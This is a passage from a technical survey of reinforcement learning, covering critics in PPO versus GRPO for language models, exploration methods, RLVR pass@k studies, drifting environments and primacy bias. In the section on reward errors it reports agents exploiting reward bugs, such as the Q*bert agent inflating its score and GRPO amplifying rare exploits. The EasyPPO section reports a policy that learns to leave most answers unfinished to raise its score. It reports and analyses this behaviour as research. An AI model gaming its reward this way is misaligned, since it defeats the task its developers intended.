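Double Q-learning can also underestimate values. Suppose the two actions are worth 0.5 and 0, with the same errors as before. The ordinary maximum averages 0.875, or 0.375 too high. Double Q-learning picks the worse action one time in four, so its estimate averages 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 0.125 too low. The error is smaller here, and it makes the agent cautious instead of optimistic.

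*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) adapted the idea to DQN. The current network chooses the action and the existing target network evaluates it, so no additional network is needed. Across 49 Atari games, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human tester's. Because the target network is an old copy of the current one, the two share many errors and some overestimation remains. Some later methods take the lower of two estimates, which reduces overestimation more but can undervalue good actions.

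None of these methods corrects a systematic error in the reward, because both sets of estimates learn it.

### Why language-model developers dropped the critic

The critic in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates V(s) for the current policy. It uses no maximum over actions, and its data come from the current policy or a recent one, so the failures described above are less likely. Developers often limit bootstrapping as well. They complain mainly that critics are inaccurate and use too many computing resources.

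*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, performed well with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The developers cited critics' memory use, added code complexity and unreliable value estimates. A critic is usually a second network stored and trained alongside the policy, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses instead. Yang and colleagues find that critic-free methods now dominate language-model training.

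*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) compared PPO's learned critic with several substitutes in classical control problems. The critic did substantially better in every environment except CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The paper suggests that critic-free methods suit language models better because these models start from a strong pretrained policy and their tasks have a clear end. But these conditions don't rule out that a better critic would help.

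### What goes wrong inside the critic

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible explanation, that critics are too small. It froze a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained critics to predict the model's chance of success from partial answers. Critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, and results varied sharply with the random seed. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score were more accurate at every size and improved with size.

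General ability was not enough to predict value accurately either. GPT-5, prompted to make the same predictions, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Shan and colleagues attribute this gap to the definition of value, which depends on whether a particular model will finish the problem correctly. Predicting it therefore requires knowledge of that model as well as of mathematics.

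Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics often miss changes within a response. They estimated the true values by letting the model continue many times from the same point. These values sometimes jumped after a decisive step, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. The training target contributes to this. With a single reward R at the end and no discounting, every position in the response has the target R, and the average squared error is

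(mean prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response

Suppose a response passes through two states with true values of 0.4 and 0.9 and then succeeds. The correct predictions have an average squared error of 0.185, while predicting 0.65 for both gives 0.1225. With enough responses from each state, the correct predictions would have the lower error, because many responses from the first state would fail. But a language model seldom reaches the same long text twice, so the critic has to generalise from single outcomes.

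Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three widely spaced positions in each response, with a fourth near the end of long ones. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.60 to 45.57. When the critic was trained at three randomly placed positions, the average was 36.59, so using fewer positions did not by itself raise the score.

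### Critics that mislead their developers or change the goal

Developers often check a critic by measuring the share of the variation in its targets that it explains. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, showed that this check can fail when the targets are bootstrapped, because they then include the critic's own earlier predictions. The critic can match such targets closely while predicting the actual reward badly. In their experiment, the measure quickly approached its maximum of 1 while training remained unstable.

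Their method trains the critic on final rewards and keeps its predictions within the range of possible rewards. On mathematics problems, it sampled one response per prompt and matched or exceeded a critic-free baseline that sampled 16. It used more prompts, so both methods sampled the same total number of responses, but this comparison leaves out the computation and memory the critic needs.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the critic's training data can change the policy's objective. Developers often discard responses that reach the length limit, because their rewards reflect unfinished work. If they discard these responses for both the policy and the critic, and the critic is accurate, training maximises reward among finished responses only. A policy that finishes one answer in ten and gets 80% of those right then scores higher than one that finishes every answer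 and gets 60% right. In a coding experiment, the share of unfinished responses rose towards 100%.

EasyPPO keeps unfinished responses in the critic's training data and gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely. Without this weighting, noisy prompts can dominate the critic's updates, even though zero-mean noise leaves the correct value unchanged. EasyPPO improved on PPO by 1.92 points in coding, 1.46 in mathematics and 3.74 in search. These comparisons used one run per method and did not include GRPO. When the coding experiment was repeated with three runs per method, two runs of the strongest alternative collapsed and no EasyPPO runs did.

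### Does restoring the critic help?

Two of these studies report average mathematics scores for GRPO, a standard critic and a redesigned critic. The studies use different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study and policy size | GRPO | Standard critic | Redesigned critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 39.26 | 37.60 | 45.57 |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 47.91 | 48.50 | 50.51 |
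| Shan and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50.22 | 50.39 | 51.90 |

A standard critic performs about as well as GRPO, and slightly worse at 4 billion parameters. The redesigned critics lead by 1.7 to 6.3 points, but the researchers were each testing their own method. Shan and colleagues' critic also uses about 2.1 times as much compute per training iteration as standard PPO.

Wei and colleagues offer a reason why such comparisons can disagree. Most use a single batch size, and the better method may depend on it. A larger batch averages out noise but doesn't remove the bias that comes from bootstrapping on an inaccurate critic. They approximate how closely an update points in the correct direction by

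c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of responses in the batch, c is the agreement that would remain with unlimited data and ν measures the noise. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 responses PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.45. With 1,600 responses PPO scores 0.78 and GRPO 0.89. The two are equal at about 430.

The training results broadly followed this pattern across more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or led at 1,024 and 4,096. On computer-terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. In a simulated pendulum task with a heavily bootstrapped critic, the batch size at which GRPO took the lead rose from 4 to 65,536 as episodes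 lengthened from 5 actions to 200.

The critic saved computation only when samples were scarce. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO reached the same performance as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. These estimates favour critics when developers can sample only small batches of long agent runs. But the terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to the grading tests, which many real tasks lack.

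## Exploration under sparse, noisy and wrong rewards

Exploration means choosing actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them. The agent loses some reward by exploring, because most of those actions really are worse. But Q-learning is only guaranteed to converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. A better critic doesn't help with actions the agent never takes.

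### Bandits and regret

The bandit problem isolates this choice. There is one state and several options, each with an unknown average reward, like a row of slot machines. The regret after T rounds is the expected reward the agent has lost by not always choosing the best option:

Regret(T) = Tμ* − E[ μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T) ]

Here μ(a) is the average reward of option a, and μ* is the highest of these averages. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, its regret grows in proportion to T. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no method that does well on every bandit can make regret grow more slowly than the logarithm of T.

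Suppose each try gives a reward of 1 or 0. Option X has given a reward of 1 on 60 of 100 tries, and option Y on 5 of 10. Three standard methods choose between them differently in the next round.

Epsilon-greedy picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the higher observed average. At ε = 0.1, it chooses X 95% of the time and Y 5%. If Y's true average reward is 0.1 lower, the agent loses an average of 0.005 per round, so regret grows linearly unless ε shrinks.

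Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. UCB1, a well-known version from 2002, adds √(2 ln t / n) to each option's average reward, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. After 110 rounds, X scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91 and Y scores 0.50 + 0.97 = 1.47, so the agent tries Y. If Y gives no reward, its score falls to 0.45 + 0.93 = 1.38, which is still higher than X's, so the agent tries Y again.

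Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward. Each round, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the higher draw. If all averages were equally plausible at the start, the distributions are now Beta(61, 41) for X and Beta(6, 6) for Y, with standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.14. The algorithm would pick Y if it drew 0.57 for X and 0.63 for Y, and it picks Y in about one round in four. If Y then gives no reward, its distribution becomes Beta(6, 7).

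UCB1 and Thompson sampling achieve logarithmic regret if each option's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. As with Q-learning, zero-mean noise only slows learning, but systematic error misdirects it. In the news app from the first section, UCB1 almost always shows B, the more popular but less valuable article. This keeps regret in clicks low, but regret in true value grows by nearly 0.8 per visitor. The guarantee also fails when payoffs drift, because an agent that has settled on one option rarely rechecks the others.

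The EXP3 algorithm does not assume fixed reward distributions. It continues to randomise its choices, which keeps regret to roughly √T relative to the best single option in hindsight, even if an opponent chose the whole sequence of rewards in advance. But this regret is also measured in the rewards the agent observes, so EXP3 does not protect against a wrong reward.

### Bonuses for novelty

Random exploration rarely works when rewards are sparse. If an agent must make 20 correct two-way choices before it receives any reward, random play succeeds about once in a million runs. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DQN, which explored with epsilon-greedy, scored 0 on this game in the 2015 results.

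Researchers therefore add an exploration bonus for reaching something new. The simplest bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) counts visits to state s and β sets the bonus's weight. In a video game almost no screen recurs exactly, so the counts would stay near zero. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes pseudo-count methods, which replace the table of counts with a model that estimates each screen's probability. If the model gives a screen probability q before seeing it once more and q′ afterward, the pseudo-count is q(1 − q′)/(q′ − q). For q = 1/100 and q′ = 2/101 this equals 1, the count a table would hold if the screen had appeared once in 100 observations.

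Another approach rewards prediction error. The agent learns a model of its environment and receives a bonus proportional to the difference between the predicted and actual outcome (*Curiosity in Hindsight*, 2022). *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) found that agents with this bonus and no other reward learned to play many Atari games. The paper attributes this to game design, which leads players through new scenes as they progress. In some games exploring did not earn points, so the bonus is itself a proxy for the score.

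In random network distillation (RND), also from 2018, a fixed network with random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The bonus is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and doesn't involve predicting the future.

These methods raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with pseudo-counts averaged about 3,400 points in 2016. RND averaged about 8,200 in 2018, using far more game play, compared with a human average of about 4,750. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, averaged more than 43,000, and more than 650,000 when its developers supplied knowledge of the game. In its first stage, it kept an archive of places it had reached, restored the simulator to one of them and explored from there. Restoring a saved state is seldom possible outside a simulator. A second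 stage then trained a policy to repeat the best runs despite random disturbances.

### The noisy TV

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber identified a weakness in prediction-error bonuses. If a maze contains a television that shows random pictures, the agent can never learn to predict them, so the bonus never disappears.

Suppose the television has one pixel, which is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. In an ordinary room the error might be 1 on the first visit and halve on each later one. From the fourth visit on, the television gives a larger reward than the room. At γ = 0.99, watching it forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, so the agent will ignore an exit worth 10.

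*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* put such a television in a maze, and learning slowed sharply. The paper notes that this can happen even when the environment isn't random. A poor model or a partial view can make regular events just as unpredictable to the agent.

Count bonuses shrink as the agent sees the same thing more often, so a television that repeats a few pictures eventually stops attracting the agent, but one that always shows new pictures doesn't. RND has the same problem. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that RND gave its highest bonuses to the television in a 3D maze. Of the curiosity methods it tested, only RND with the paper's own memory module outperformed an agent with no bonus, and only moderately.

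Some remedies try to separate noise from novelty:

- One method predicts only those features of the scene that the agent can affect. This removes a television that plays by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* recounts that the method failed when experimenters gave the agent a remote control.
- That paper's own method estimates how noisy each outcome is and discounts the bonus accordingly. In the one-pixel example, subtracting the variance of 0.25 leaves nothing.
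- *Curiosity in Hindsight* lets the model use a learned summary of the unpredictable part of an outcome after the event. The remaining error then reflects what the agent has yet to learn.
- RIDE, which *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, rewards actions that cause large changes, but reduces the bonus for repeated visits within an episode.

The oldest remedy is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning the fall in its prediction error. The one-pixel television gives no reward once the agent predicts 0.5, while the ordinary room gives rewards of 0.5, then 0.25 and so on until the agent has learned it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) builds on this idea but still calls robust exploration around such distractions an open problem.

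### When the search finds an error in the reward

An agent that searches widely will also find mistakes in the reward. Suppose a bug gives an enormous score and random play triggers it once in a million runs. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of triggering it is 0.1%, so the developers will probably see only sensible behaviour. Over ten million runs, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000.

GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, so when a rare exploit is rewarded, the update makes it more likely and it appears more often in later groups. A reward error that hardly affected average reward at the start of training can come to dominate it. Checking the reward on ordinary behaviour before training would not have revealed the problem.

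In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues found an example in the Atari game Q*bert. After finishing the first level, their agent jumped between platforms seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

A novelty bonus can lead the agent to find reward bugs sooner, because it sends the agent to situations that developers are less likely to have tested. Defences against the noisy TV problem don't help, because they target unpredictable outcomes, and a bug that gives reward every time is predictable. Restricting the search helps, but it also keeps the agent from finding good solutions that are equally rare.

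### Exploration that cannot be undone

In a bandit, a bad choice affects the reward for only one round, but some real choices are permanent. Suppose an agent must pick one of two unmarked doors that lock behind it. Every step behind one door gives a reward of 1, and every step behind the other gives 0. If a coin toss decided which door is the good one, any agent picks wrongly half the time and has an average regret of T/2 over T steps. No exploration method can improve on this, because the agent can only learn what is behind a door by going through it, and then it can't go back.

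Q-learning's guarantee fails here too, because the agent can't return to try the other door. It needs information from another source, such as a simulator, human demonstrations or a supervisor who approves risky actions. In 2012 Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed limiting exploration to policies that keep the probability of being able to return above a chosen level. This protects the agent only to the extent that its beliefs about the environment are correct, and the agent may never visit the best states.

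Irreversible effects can also distort the data. If a health app tests a badly timed message and the recipient deletes the app, the learner receives no more rewards from that person. An average over the remaining users then makes the message look less harmful than it was.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Language models explore mainly by random sampling. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token, and the program draws one. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

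H = −Σ π(v | s) ln π(v | s)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06.

Entropy collapse is a rapid loss of this spread during training. A rewarded answer becomes more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. An alternative with a 50% chance of being sampled appears in 99.6% of groups of eight, but one with a 1% chance appears in under 8%. Once all eight answers are the same, GRPO makes no update.

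Developers can encourage exploration by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, or by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. Yang and colleagues report strong results both with and without such bonuses. They note that entropy is higher at tokens where the model plans its next step, so spreading a bonus evenly over the text is inefficient. Bonuses for improbable tokens recreate a form of the noisy TV problem, because a model can earn them by writing incoherently. Even when the model's varied outputs are fluent, they may be different wordings of the same strategy.

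Noisy labels are another reason to delay the loss of entropy. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, raised entropy early in training and lowered it later. In locating items in screenshots, this increased accuracy from 76.2% to 80.2% with half the labels wrong. With every label wrong, accuracy still rose from 71.0% to 75.8%, so the benefit can't come only from picking out the correct labels. In classifying pets by breed with half the labels wrong, the method made almost no difference (68.4% against 68.5%).

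### Does RLVR find new solutions?

RLVR trains a model on its own samples, so researchers disagree about whether it can find solutions that the base model (the model before RLVR) cannot. They usually compare the two models' pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RLVR mostly shifts probability among solutions the base model can already produce. Their trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models solved more when both had many attempts (large k). The base models could already sample the reasoning paths that the trained models used, and six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which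 trains a model on a teacher model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

Later in 2025, *ProRL* argued that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested this more directly on families of synthetic programming problems that pretrained models failed to solve even after many attempts. After a long period of training with almost no reward, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

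Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that a model learns to solve some new problems during training but loses the ability to solve others. Their base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 test problems. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these at least once, but only 38 by the end of training. During training, it also lost the ability to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

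Chance explains some of these changes. If a problem's true success probability had not changed, a single success among the 512 attempts would fall in the later batch half the time, and five successes would all fall there only 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 70 early gains had five or more successes, while 32 of the 152 losses had five or more before training. The evidence is therefore stronger for losses than for gains.

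Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem with one success in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further updates can't raise it, but they still narrow the range of the model's answers. When the researchers trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on these problems lowered the probability of wrong answers, whereas GRPO would have made no update. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and one run per method.

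*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) examined whether the reported crossings were statistically sound. Of nine public models tested at common length limits, only one narrowly showed both an early lead and a later loss, and that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The length limit itself could create or hide a crossing, because base models write longer answers and reach the limit more often.

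On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models beat their base models at small k but fell behind at large k. ProRL led its base by 11.4 percentage points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.1 at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

The losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems they no longer solved, the trained models usually repeated one wrong answer. Such losses can lower average pass@k even when average p rises. For example, two problems with p = 0.01 each have a pass@256 of 0.92. If training moves one to 0.02 and the other to 0.0001, the average p rises slightly, but the average pass@256 falls to 0.51.

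Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO in four configurations and tested the results up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind. At k = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, a gap small enough to be chance. A version trained on written solutions finished 24 problems ahead, which was statistically significant.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes separating three goals: preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. Ordinary RLVR mainly serves the second. In October 2026, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) still described the matter as a debate. The experiments support the claim that RLVR can make some previously unsolved problems solvable, but that standard training often loses more than it gains at large k. They do not support the strongest claim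 on either side.

### The zero-probability barrier

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a theoretical limit on discovery. In their model of GRPO with a perfect verifier, the probability c of a correct answer to a given prompt changes at the rate

dc/dt = η [ c(1 − c) ]^(3/2)

where η is the learning rate. If c starts at 0, the rate is 0 and the model never learns the answer. Any higher starting point eventually leads to c = 1, but the time to reach 50% is about 20/η from a start of 1%, 200/η from 0.01% and 2,000/η from one in a million.

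A success probability of exactly zero is unusual in real models. The standard output formula gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text has some chance unless the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens or cuts the answer short. 256 failures in a row don't prove that the probability is zero. Yang points out that a model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, yet has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,096 attempts.

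In practice, training may never sample the answer. The equation describes an average over unlimited samples, but with groups of eight, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance per sample appears in about one group in 125,000. Unless something else raises its probability, training will usually end before the answer appears.

Two features of real training can raise it. First, a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so practice on one problem can help with another. The equation leaves this out because it follows only one prompt. Second, the reward can give partial credit. Yang and colleagues report that the training behind *RL Grokking Recipe* first gave credit for each test a program passed and only later required programs to pass all of them. With partial credit, a program that passes three tests out of ten gives the learner something to improve even if no sampled program has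 passed all ten.

Because problems share weights, training on some can also make the model worse at others. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the success rate on a problem that starts at 14 successes in 128 attempts can only rise. After ProRL's training, the model solved one such problem in none of 128 attempts. This was a test problem, so the drop probably came from training on other problems, which the equation leaves out.

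## Environments that drift, and learners that stop adapting

UCB1 and Thompson sampling give old and new rewards equal weight, which is reasonable only while each option's average reward stays the same. When the averages drift, the agent has to forget old rewards, which leaves it with fewer rewards to average out noise. Agents that use neural networks may also stop learning from new data after training for a long time.

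### Regret when the best option changes

Suppose option A pays 0.9 on average for the first half of 10,000 rounds and 0.1 for the second half, while option B does the reverse. Always choosing the same option earns 5,000, whichever option it is. EXP3's guarantee compares the agent with the best single option, so an agent that earns 5,000 has no regret by that measure, even though switching from A to B at the halfway point would have earned 9,000.

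Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best choice in each round:

Dynamic regret(T) = Σ [ μ*ₜ − E μₜ(aₜ) ]

Here μₜ(a) is the average reward of option a in round t, μ*ₜ is the highest of these averages in that round, and the sum runs over all T rounds. The agent above has a dynamic regret of 4,000.

If the averages could change without limit, no agent could keep dynamic regret low. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore capped the total amount of change with a variation budget V:

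Σ max over a of | μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a) | ≤ V

The example uses 0.8 of the budget in one jump. Eight changes of 0.1 or a slow drift over thousands of rounds could use the same amount.

With K options, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from a factor logarithmic in K. Leaving out K and constants, 10,000 rounds with a budget of 1 cost about 464. The matching figure for fixed averages is √T, or 100. (That is the worst case, in which the options are almost equally good. Logarithmic regret applies when the gaps between them stay the same as T grows.)

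In the proof, the 10,000 rounds are split into about 21.5 blocks of 464 rounds, and in each block one randomly chosen option has an average reward 0.046 higher than the others. 464 noisy rewards are too few to detect a gap that small reliably, so the agent loses up to about 0.046 × 464 ≈ 21.5 per block, which gives the total regret of 464. The changes add up to 21.5 × 0.046 ≈ 1, which is the whole budget. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the agent's average reward never approaches the best available.

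### How fast to forget

Besbes and colleagues nearly achieve this rate by restarting EXP3 at fixed intervals. With two options, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1, the interval is about 520 rounds. In their simulations with a budget of 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

Restarting discards all past rewards at once. A sliding window keeps only the last W rewards, and discounting reduces the weight of every past reward each round. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that versions of UCB using any of these three methods achieve the best possible growth rate of regret under a variation budget. The worst-case theory therefore gives little reason to prefer one method, and the designer's main decision is how quickly old rewards should lose influence.

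A constant step size in Q-learning gives older samples less weight. At α = 0.1, a sample from ten updates ago has 35% of the newest sample's weight. With a step size of 1/n, the thousandth sample moves the estimate only a thousandth of the way toward it. So the step sizes that guarantee convergence in a fixed environment also make the agent slow to adapt when the environment changes.

To see the trade-off, suppose a reward has noise with standard deviation s and its average drifts by d per round. An average of the last W rewards trails the current value by about dW/2, so its mean squared error is

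s²/W + (dW/2)²

which is smallest at W = (2s²/d²)^(1/3). In the news app from the first section, s was about 0.5 and the click rate rose by 0.0001 per showing. If a passing fashion caused that rise, the best window would be about 370 showings, with a typical error of 0.032, compared with about 0.05 for the windows of 100 and 1,000 in that section.

If the click rate drifted eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and the error would double, because a shorter window averages away less noise. Doubling the noise would raise the smallest possible error by 59%. In an environment that didn't change, the agent could offset the doubled noise by collecting four times as many rewards, but here the extra rewards would be out of date.

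### Detecting a change

Padakandla's survey models abrupt change as a series of changepoints, with the rules fixed between them. An agent can then keep all its data until it detects a changepoint, for instance by comparing a recent average with an earlier one.

Small changes are hard to detect. If a click rate near 50% falls by 10 percentage points, the agent needs about 450 showings from before the fall and 450 from after for the difference to reach three standard errors. A fall of 1 point takes about 45,000 of each. A more sensitive test reacts sooner but raises more false alarms, and each false alarm makes the agent discard good data. The agent also has to keep trying options it has rejected, because it has no other way to find out that one of them has improved.

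Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, developed MASTER, a method that needs no advance estimate of how much the environment will change. It runs several copies of an ordinary algorithm such as UCB1, with randomly scheduled durations, and follows the shortest copy currently running. Short copies detect large changes quickly, while longer ones can detect smaller changes. MASTER restarts if either of two tests indicates a change. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) explains that an agent without prior knowledge cannot identify exactly when the ordinary algorithm's guarantee has lapsed, so the tests look for the consequences of that lapse.

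MASTER's regret grows as the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where L is the number of periods in which the rules stay fixed. In the example with options A and B, L is 2 and √(LT) is about 141. Wei and Luo note that fixed restarts, windows and discounting guarantee at best L^(1/3) T^(2/3) here, or about 585. One large jump therefore adds much less regret than the same amount of change spread over many steps too small to detect, but only if the agent tests for jumps.

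### Drift with many states

In a Markov decision process (MDP), both the rewards and the transition rule can drift. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) sets a separate variation budget for each and measures regret at each step against the best long-run average reward under that step's rewards and transition rule.

An agent that estimates a changing environment from a sliding window of its last W steps can still fail. The window mixes transitions from different times, so the estimate may describe an environment that never existed. Some states may appear to take about W steps to reach, although the agent could always reach them quickly. One algorithm addresses this by widening the margin of error around the estimated transition probabilities, so the agent also considers models in which those states are easier to reach.

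For S states, A actions per state, a combined budget B and a diameter D, its regret is at most about

D B^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)

The diameter is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best route. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 5 and a budget of 1, the formula gives about 46,000 for 10,000 steps. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent could lose at most 10,000 over those steps. If we ignore constants, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss only when the number of steps, T, exceeds about 4.6 million. Wei and Luo's method improves the bound's growth to T^(2/3) if the designer knows the largest diameter.

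These analyses count steps or episodes, but a real environment also changes while the agent is computing. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has ten seconds to reach a moving box and needs one second for each policy update. If it observes the box every second, it can predict the box's position well but has time for only one update between observations. If it observes the box every three seconds, it has time for three updates and can find a better policy for the position it predicts, but the prediction is less accurate. The paper's method forecasts the environment's next rules, trains on the forecast and chooses a training time that balances forecasting error against the error from too little training. It outperformed four standard algorithms on three simulated control tasks.

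The methods need different information:

| Work | What the designer must know | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | The number of rounds and the variation budget | Rewards stay within a fixed range |
| Cheung and colleagues | The budgets, though a second version of the algorithm does without them | The diameter stays bounded |
| Wei and Luo | Neither V nor L, but the largest diameter in tasks that never end | The underlying algorithm works when rules are nearly fixed |
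| Lee and colleagues | How fast the environment changes | The agent gets a noisy reading of whatever drives the change |

All four also assume that the drift doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

### When the drift is another learner

That last assumption fails when the environment contains other agents that learn. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent gets the opposite. If the opponent showed heads with a fixed probability of 60%, the matcher would face an ordinary bandit problem, with average rewards of 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. But the opponent is also learning, so that probability can change, and the matcher's average rewards change with it.

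Suppose each player responds to the other's last coin. After both show heads, the matcher repeats heads and the opponent switches to tails. The matcher then switches to tails, and the opponent responds by returning to heads. After four rounds both show heads again, and the cycle repeats. The matcher's reward for heads reverses every two rounds, so the total variation grows in proportion to T and the bounds for drifting bandits give no useful guarantee. Averaging rewards over a long window doesn't help either, because heads and tails then look equally good.

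Learning more gradually doesn't stop the cycling. Let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the opponent show heads. The matcher's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If each player follows the gradient of its own expected reward with step size η, then

p ← p + 2η(2q − 1)
q ← q − 2η(2p − 1)

The only equilibrium is p = q = 0.5, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 with η = 0.05, the pair (p, q) circles that point about once every 32 updates and moves 2% further from it with each update. After 86 updates, the opponent's probability of showing heads reaches 1. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

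Khetarpal and colleagues describe treating the opponent's behaviour as a hidden part of the state. This restores fixed rules in principle, but the matcher must then infer how its opponent learns. Dynamic regret also becomes harder to interpret, because making the better choice in one round might have changed how the opponent behaved in the next. The same difficulty arises in performative environments, whose rules depend on the learner's own policy.

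### Primacy bias

Forgetting old data helps only if the agent can still learn from new data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that early training can prevent this learning. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

In one experiment, two agents were trained to make a simulated four-legged robot run, using soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. One trained normally. The other collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them and then continued as normal. The second agent did not recover, even after almost a million more steps.

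Poor behaviour produces poor data, so the data could have been the problem. To test this, the researchers trained a new network on the stored experience of an agent that had performed badly because it made nine updates per step. The new agent learned quickly, which showed that the data was good enough and the old network had failed to learn from it.

Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network periodically while keeping the stored experience. Scores dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Across control tasks, resets raised the average score of SAC from 501 to 656 and of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. On 26 Atari games, they raised a third algorithm's score from 0.380 to 0.478. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Resets did not help on some tasks, and deleting the stored experience as well made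 performance much worse.

### Loss of plasticity

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training continues for much longer. A network that loses plasticity becomes less able to learn new things. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses old skills.

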